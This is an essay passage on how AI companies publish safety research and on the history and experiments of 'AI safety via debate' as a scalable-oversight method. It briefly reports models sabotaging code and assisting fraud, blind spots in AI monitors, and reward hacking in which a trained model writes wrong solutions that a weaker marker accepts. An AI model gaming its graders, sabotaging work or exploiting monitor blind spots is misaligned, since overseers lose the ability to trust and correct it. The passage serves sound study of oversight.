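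OpenAI also wrote that the blog would carry work that otherwise would not have been published, so the blog probably took few papers away from ICML or NeurIPS. But it shows that by 2025 some safety researchers at OpenAI wanted a way to publish that required less of them than a paper.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its main results on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, named after the type of neural network behind current language models. The articles are long web pages with interactive diagrams. The format comes from Distill, which Chris Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers of MIRI's papers, helped edit.

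Distill's editors set it up to connect academic publishing with the web. They believed that researchers produced too few explanations, visualisations and interactive articles because universities did not count them as real publications. They thought more people would make them if they could get academic credit by publishing them in a proper journal.

In July 2021, the editors suspended Distill and gave up the theory that a journal would lead institutions to take interactive articles seriously. They wrote that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by the existence of a journal (Distill, 2021). They saw the main obstacle as the effort of producing interactive articles, which require both scientific and design skill. Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours helping the authors on some early articles. The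 editors offered no data on how universities had treated Distill's authors, but they had run the journal for several years.

Being a journal also made Distill's work harder. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article then had to help decide whether to reject it. Few people were interested in writing in this style, so a fair number of the articles came from the editors, and critics saw this as self-promotion. To avoid that appearance, Distill had turned down several articles by its editors that its team thought valuable.

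The editors concluded that most papers were better off on their authors' own websites. They accepted that peer review can catch errors, filter out weak work and give feedback to junior researchers who have no other source of it. But they thought authors usually get faster and more useful comments from colleagues, because authors can push the process along and colleagues are trying to help instead of deciding whether to accept the paper. This argument is convincing for a well-connected team at Anthropic, but not for a student who knows nobody in the field and can't arrange such a review.

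Distill hosted the original Circuits project from March 2020 to April 2021, in which Olah and others tried to work out, piece by piece, how image-recognition networks compute their answers. At Anthropic, Olah and his colleagues began the same kind of study on language models. They created the Transformer Circuits Thread for it because they thought interpretability research gained a lot from interactive articles, but Distill was no longer available and a conference would have required a PDF.

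The site also carries much smaller pieces. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and says the team is unlikely to write papers about some of them. Delaney and colleagues let each company decide what counted as a paper, so they included the updates in their count because Anthropic's website listed them as a paper.

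Readers seem to accept research published as web pages. When Anthropic released two long studies of its Claude models in March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was delighted that neither was a PDF and praised their linkable sections and interactive diagrams. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a host of the podcast Latent Space called the team's recent work "Transformer Circuits", after what he took to be "the name of the publication". Researchers who publish on a website that people treat as a publication get much of the recognition that a conference would give them, at least among people who already follow the subject.

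Anthropic's alignment researchers also publish on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. In mid-2026, the blog listed case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, a benchmark of the blind spots in systems that monitor AI, and a framework for testing control methods. Control was one of the two categories in which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers in 2024. Conference reviewers know how to judge experiments like those on the blog, so Anthropic's choice of outlet has little to do with whether the work can be tested. Some of it may reach a conference later.

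| Company | Conference safety papers with its staff | Outlets of its own for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | A Medium blog, mostly to share papers |
| OpenAI | 74 | An alignment research blog since December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 51 | The Transformer Circuits Thread and the Alignment Science Blog |

Anthropic has the most developed sites and the fewest conference papers, while Google DeepMind, which sees the least need for a site, has the most papers. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and there are other reasons for the order. The count begins in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, and Google DeepMind absorbed a large part of Google's other AI research in 2023.

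### Did safety teams adopt the habits of machine learning?

The companies publish differently, which suggests that the employer matters more than habits researchers formed during their doctorates. This counts against the simplest version of the company-norms explanation, that researchers brought the conference habit with them from university. If they had, they would probably have taken it to any employer, and the companies would publish in much the same way. Some researchers certainly had the training, such as Tomek Korbak, who wrote a doctorate on aligning language models before he worked at Anthropic and then OpenAI. The only habit that clearly moved from company to company was Olah's, which was to publish outside conferences.

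Companies might also have a reason to let staff publish. Delaney and colleagues expected safety research to help a company attract customers and talented staff. However, a well-known result brings that benefit wherever it is published, and a web page with the company's logo may serve it better than a PDF in the NeurIPS proceedings. The compiler of a *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* thought that companies had too little incentive to publish safety research, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The compiler hoped that a public list with quality scores would give companies more credit, but stopped work on it, mainly because suitable scorers would be hard to find.

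Winning the respect of colleagues is a more plausible motive, at least for the kind of research people did. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had criticised and then co-written Turner's paper on power-seeking. He described machine learning as "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments", because theories of how neural networks work had often failed to predict the results of experiments. He thought there was a strong argument that a network trained with a correct reward will not necessarily end up pursuing that reward, but said many machine learning researchers would still want to see it happen.

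Shah shared some of this caution and said that much of the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum would not change his mind much either. He expected to have most of his impact by advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. To do that, a safety researcher needs experiments that colleagues will believe. Acceptance at ICML might help a little, but colleagues can read the results internally long before a conference reviews them.

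By 2023, alignment researchers also had less need to win over their colleagues. Shah said that DeepMind had the capabilities to build many useful products, and that the hard part was making the models behave well enough to release. Colleagues who had never thought much about AGI had become somewhat more receptive to arguments about risk. Once a product team needs alignment research, the researchers no longer have to prove themselves by publishing at NeurIPS to get its attention.

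### Tighter review since 2022

Before ChatGPT, DeepMind and OpenAI gave their researchers considerable freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that there was still room for research with no obvious product. He thought staying insulated would probably be harder now. According to Transformer, both companies began to restrict what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

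The anonymous former OpenAI employee who described the company's large review apparatus also said it affected which research people chose to do. People who expect a refusal question whether a project is worth months of work. Lists of papers omit this research because it is never written up. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, the review would particularly restrict safety research, which is mostly about what can go wrong.

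Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, April 2025) summarised a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy that made it harder to publish. The report covered AI research in general, and safety papers may have been easier to publish. Still, a researcher who had worked on the MONA paper wrote on LessWrong that any new safety blog would have to deal with Google's "internal publication restrictions". Semafor reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that by January 2026 companies across the industry were withholding research they might once have shared.

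None of these accounts singles out Anthropic. Its sites suggest its researchers can publish a great deal, including unflattering findings about how current models behave, but the sites can't show what the company has held back.

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 concerned contact with outsiders rather than papers. The company dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety there. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three replied that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation of a security incident, and the three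 wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for that work as it went along.

The letter from Korbak and colleagues describes OpenAI more favourably than the former employee did. Until that week, they wrote, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. Both accounts can be true, since a company may welcome argument and private consultation while controlling what appears in public. Korbak and colleagues feared that the dismissals would frighten the remaining staff, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

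Company researchers kept publishing at the conferences despite tighter review. All organisations together had only 114 safety papers accepted from 2019 to 2022, so most of the papers with authors from the three companies almost certainly came later, after review had begun to tighten. Under the company-norms explanation, the number of such papers should have fallen then. The explanation better fits work that the companies lead themselves, much of which now goes to their own sites.

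Norms at DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have weakly favoured publishing at conferences in the early years, when few safety papers appeared there anyway. In Riedel and Deibel's figures, both companies contributed to the fall in 2020. Since about 2022, company norms seem to have steered researchers away from conferences, most clearly at Anthropic, whose interpretability team never depended on them. Company researchers still publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in large part because they work with students and fellows who need the papers. Rules on working with outsiders could therefore affect the number of conference papers with company authors more than the review of the companies' own manuscripts does.

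## AI safety via debate, before and after capable language models

The influence of testability, as opposed to company rules, grants or credentials, is easiest to see by following one alignment idea from before capable language models to after. Debate is a good example because OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018, when models were too weak to try it properly, and others have been testing it since.

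### The 2018 proposal

Training an AI system on human judgements works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered what to do when people can't, a problem now known as scalable oversight. They proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning.

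In one example from "AI safety via debate", the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge had thought of neither the problem nor the solution, but can assess each one when a debater raises it.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest debater will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so both systems do best by being honest. The judge can then be much less capable than the debaters.

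A mathematical example shows how much debate might help a weak judge. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only check whether a single number is prime. Alice gives a total and the number of primes below 500,000, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to divide it in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check. If Bob plays well, Alice can't win with a false total.

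Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They called this only an analogy, because people do not assess arguments as reliably as a program checks for primes. The first worry on their list was that people might believe "whatever they want to hear".

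### An experiment on handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but wrote that dialogue models were still far from human performance. They ran their only machine experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few bright pixels from each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. In a debate, two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels. They could not fake a pixel, but the player arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. OpenAI illustrated the game with a 5 that one player tried to pass off as a 6 by revealing pixels along the curve at the bottom.

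A search program chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, and the players did not learn anything. In the main version, the liar had to name a wrong digit before each game, and the honest player had to win against all nine wrong digits for each image.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar names a digit in advance | With debate, liar can change digit |
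|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Debate helped much more when the lying debater had to commit to one answer. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but they had only played this game informally.

OpenAI released the preprint with a blog post. A link post on LessWrong, *AI Safety via Debate*, brought it to the forum, where people wrote their own posts about it for years. Irving and colleagues may never have submitted it to a conference. If they had, reviewers would have found an experiment with a standard dataset, a baseline and a large improvement. But the experiment involved no language and no human judge, and it did little to show that lies are hard to defend in a real argument.

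### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

Some researchers tried debates between people. In 2020, Beth Barnes described on the Alignment Forum how a dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in two workshop papers that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text.

Language models were improving at the same time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to help with difficult tasks. People using the chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. Bowman and colleagues took this as a sign that scalable oversight would be "tractable to study with present models". Four years earlier, Irving and colleagues had said that dialogue models were not ready. Both remarks,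 made without hindsight, support the testability explanation.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed the experiment that many later studies copied. They took questions from QuALITY, a public dataset of long texts with multiple-choice questions, and kept those that people answered correctly after reading the text but often got wrong after a quick look. The texts were old science fiction stories, so judges could not already know the answers. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

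Michael and colleagues compared debate with a baseline they called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge decides whether to believe it. This imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which a system learns to sound right whether or not it is.

Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, collected the debates from February to August 2023. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

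Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debate work with models on the same kind of question. Their strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and the program kept the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges were both language models and people. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept 21 after a test phase.

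| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not reported | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. People who judged debates without reading the story did about as well as readers in an earlier study, who scored 89%. The model judges did worse. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story and 76% when it relied on a debate.

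Khan and colleagues also tested the claim about lies. As they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because debaters with the correct answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. As they made consultants, who argue without an opponent, more persuasive, judges became less accurate. This is some evidence that an opponent makes it harder for a persuasive speaker to mislead a judge. But the debaters could prove their quotations were genuine, and their developers had already trained them to be honest, so the result might not hold for a deceptive model or a subject without a text to quote.

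### Mixed results on other tasks

Khan and colleagues made a general claim in their paper's title but tested only one type of task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. The team at Google DeepMind had models produce about five million responses.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate usually beat a judge answering alone, although judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Part of the gain in the story experiments therefore came from the debaters'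 quotations, which gave the judge information it could not get any other way.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming problems and visual puzzles in which the judge had access to all the information. One model proposed a solution, and another could agree with it or criticise it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just repeating it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

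In these experiments the models argued but did not learn from winning or losing, although the 2018 proposal was for a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model marking its solutions. On its own, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the marker accepted. When the same model also learned to criticise the solutions, the marker remained accurate for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, while a model trained with perfect marking reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the criticisms, because the critic otherwise won almost every time by writing more.

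Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, addressed the worry that people believe what they want to hear. Their study, which NeurIPS accepted for this year's conference, asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy on the question under debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy did not help.

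Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might reduce the problem. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Language models were less reliable as judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

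### A shared task, baseline and score

These results gave conference reviewers something familiar to assess, which the holiday example had not. A reviewer without an opinion on superintelligence can still ask whether 76% is a real improvement on 54%, whether consultancy is a fair comparison, and whether the gain would hold on another task. The results don't settle whether debate will work on systems more capable than people.

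Only part of this came from language models. QuALITY came from researchers studying how well models read long texts, and several of them also ran the 2022 debate experiments. Michael and colleagues added consultancy while working with human debaters. Models made the same test easy to repeat, so later groups could change one part at a time. Kenton and colleagues based their 2024 prompts on Khan and colleagues', changed the tasks, and found that much of the benefit went away.

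Repeating experiments also gave researchers more reasons to write papers, because each new model, task or type of judge raises a question small enough for one conference paper. This may be partly why testable topics grow so quickly, but researchers won't necessarily learn much about alignment from each new paper.

### What open models changed for universities

Khan and colleagues experimented mainly with company-owned models. They thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for access through programmes for outside researchers, and Anthropic for additional money. Such access lets a university group query a strong model without owning the computers that run it, but the company decides how far outsiders can alter the model and when to withdraw it.

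Anyone can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can retrain it or change how it works inside. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) of New York University retrained Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. They used a copy of its smallest version that another company had adapted to take in a whole story. They first trained it on debates that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had already collected, then had it practise against itself.

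Three university researchers carried out a small version of the 2018 proposal to train models through debate. The training made judges about four percentage points more accurate, while similar training did not help consultants, who argue without an opponent. One debate was about why a family was travelling together. One debater argued that the family wanted to colonise planets, quoting a character who hoped to raise many children in a new community. The other argued that they wanted money, quoting a grandfather who boasted of a hundred million dollars.

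They still depended on a company for the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. Similarly, Carro and colleagues could give instructions to any model, but they could plant a belief by changing a model's internal activity only in the three small open models they used.

Open models have not given universities the same research capabilities as companies. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment used a private model, a private set of problems and a private training method, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. Kenton and colleagues compare it with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on an open Qwen model, in which the critic learned to fool the judge. They suspect that the task was too easy for that model. A university group that can't afford a larger model or a harder task may be unable to test this.

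### The ICML awards of 2024

ICML gave the paper by Khan and colleagues a best paper award in 2024 and placed it in a session of talks called "Alignment". A LessWrong post counted about a third of that year's ICML best papers as relevant to safety.

AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024) lists ten best papers, and three of them fit that description if it is read generously. One is the debate paper. Another presents a method for sampling particular kinds of output from a language model, which its inventors suggested using to find harmful responses. In the third, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a commercial OpenAI model by sending it ordinary queries, for less than $20. The other seven were mostly about generating images and video, privacy, datasets and the theory of learning.

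Only the debate paper was directly about alignment. Safety papers made up about 4% of what the three conferences accepted in 2024, so one award in ten would not be surprising, but three in ten would be a high share. All three winners worked with language models that outsiders could run or query, which fits the testability explanation. But there are few awards, and a small committee chooses them. ICML named six outstanding papers in 2025 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025) and two in 2026 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2026 award winners*, 2026), and with two winners, one safety paper would be half the total.

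### Did better models bring debate to the conferences?

Khan and colleagues cite earlier debate research that had not reached the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The 2018 proposal and the study by Michael and colleagues were preprints, the negative results of 2022 were workshop papers, and Barnes's work and a 2023 report from Anthropic were on the Alignment Forum. Two debate papers then appeared at ICML in 2024, the year safety papers surged.

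Researchers could run experiments on debate before there were good language models. The digits experiment needed only an image classifier, and by 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík had used debate to train one, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Debates between people needed no models at all. So being able to run an experiment was not enough, because the experiment also had to resemble the situation that worried alignment researchers. Language models came much closer to that situation than a classifier looking at six pixels.

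Models also made experiments possible that would have been impractical with people. Khan and colleagues compared 20 versions of a debater that differed in skill and found that persuasive debaters helped judges. Researchers can't make a student debater slightly more persuasive and then repeat the same debate. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models.

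The direction of the results could also explain some of the difference. The 2022 studies found no benefit and appeared at workshops, while Khan and colleagues found a large benefit and won an award. Conferences tend to favour positive findings, so debate research may have needed one to be accepted at a main conference. However, NeurIPS accepted Carro and colleagues' study, in which debate helped people but often failed to help models.

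The second ICML paper of 2024, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is harder to explain by testability. The original theory unrealistically assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. The paper removed this assumption and proved that, in several settings, an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem. The judge needs to consult people only a fixed number of times. For example, a person might have to read only a few sentences of a contract, however long it is.

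The proofs did not depend on any language model, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues could have written them in 2019. Conference reviewers could check them by reading the mathematics, as with Turner's power-seeking theorem, which NeurIPS had accepted in 2021. Better models may have helped by making debate seem more urgent, but growing funding and public interest could also have helped. Theoretical work has continued with *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to prove its answer to the judge.

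Irving, the first author of the original proposal, released his early alignment work as a preprint and later co-authored the ICML theory paper. Much of the experimental work involved Samuel Bowman, a language processing researcher at New York University who also worked at Anthropic. He co-authored the 2022 workshop papers and the papers by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described his debate research as having "gradually grown as a fork" of older alignment ideas, and singled out the 2018 paper. Bowman came from a field that already published at conferences, so his case is closer to a conference researcher taking up alignment than to an alignment researcher moving to conferences.

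Khan and colleagues' paper also shows how hard it is to separate testability from money and careers. Its lead author, Akbir Khan, was a doctoral student at University College London, supported by the British government's research funder and a fund linked to effective altruism. MATS paid two of the other main authors for part of the project, and further co-authors worked at Anthropic and Redwood Research. OpenAI and Anthropic helped with access to their models. Without that help, the experiment would have been possible in principle but perhaps too expensive for this team.

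In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported Anthropic's debate experiments on the Alignment Forum. According to *Arguing for the truth*, a LessWrong post about another debate experiment, Anthropic's experiments used Claude models and a modified version of QuALITY. Radhakrishnan also co-authored the paper that Khan and colleagues sent to ICML, which asked nearly the same question with similar models and data at about the same time. The forum report was less ready for a conference because it was a progress update and had no human judges. But Radhakrishnan had a job at Anthropic, while a doctoral student and two MATS fellows did much of the work on the ICML paper and had more to gain from its acceptance.
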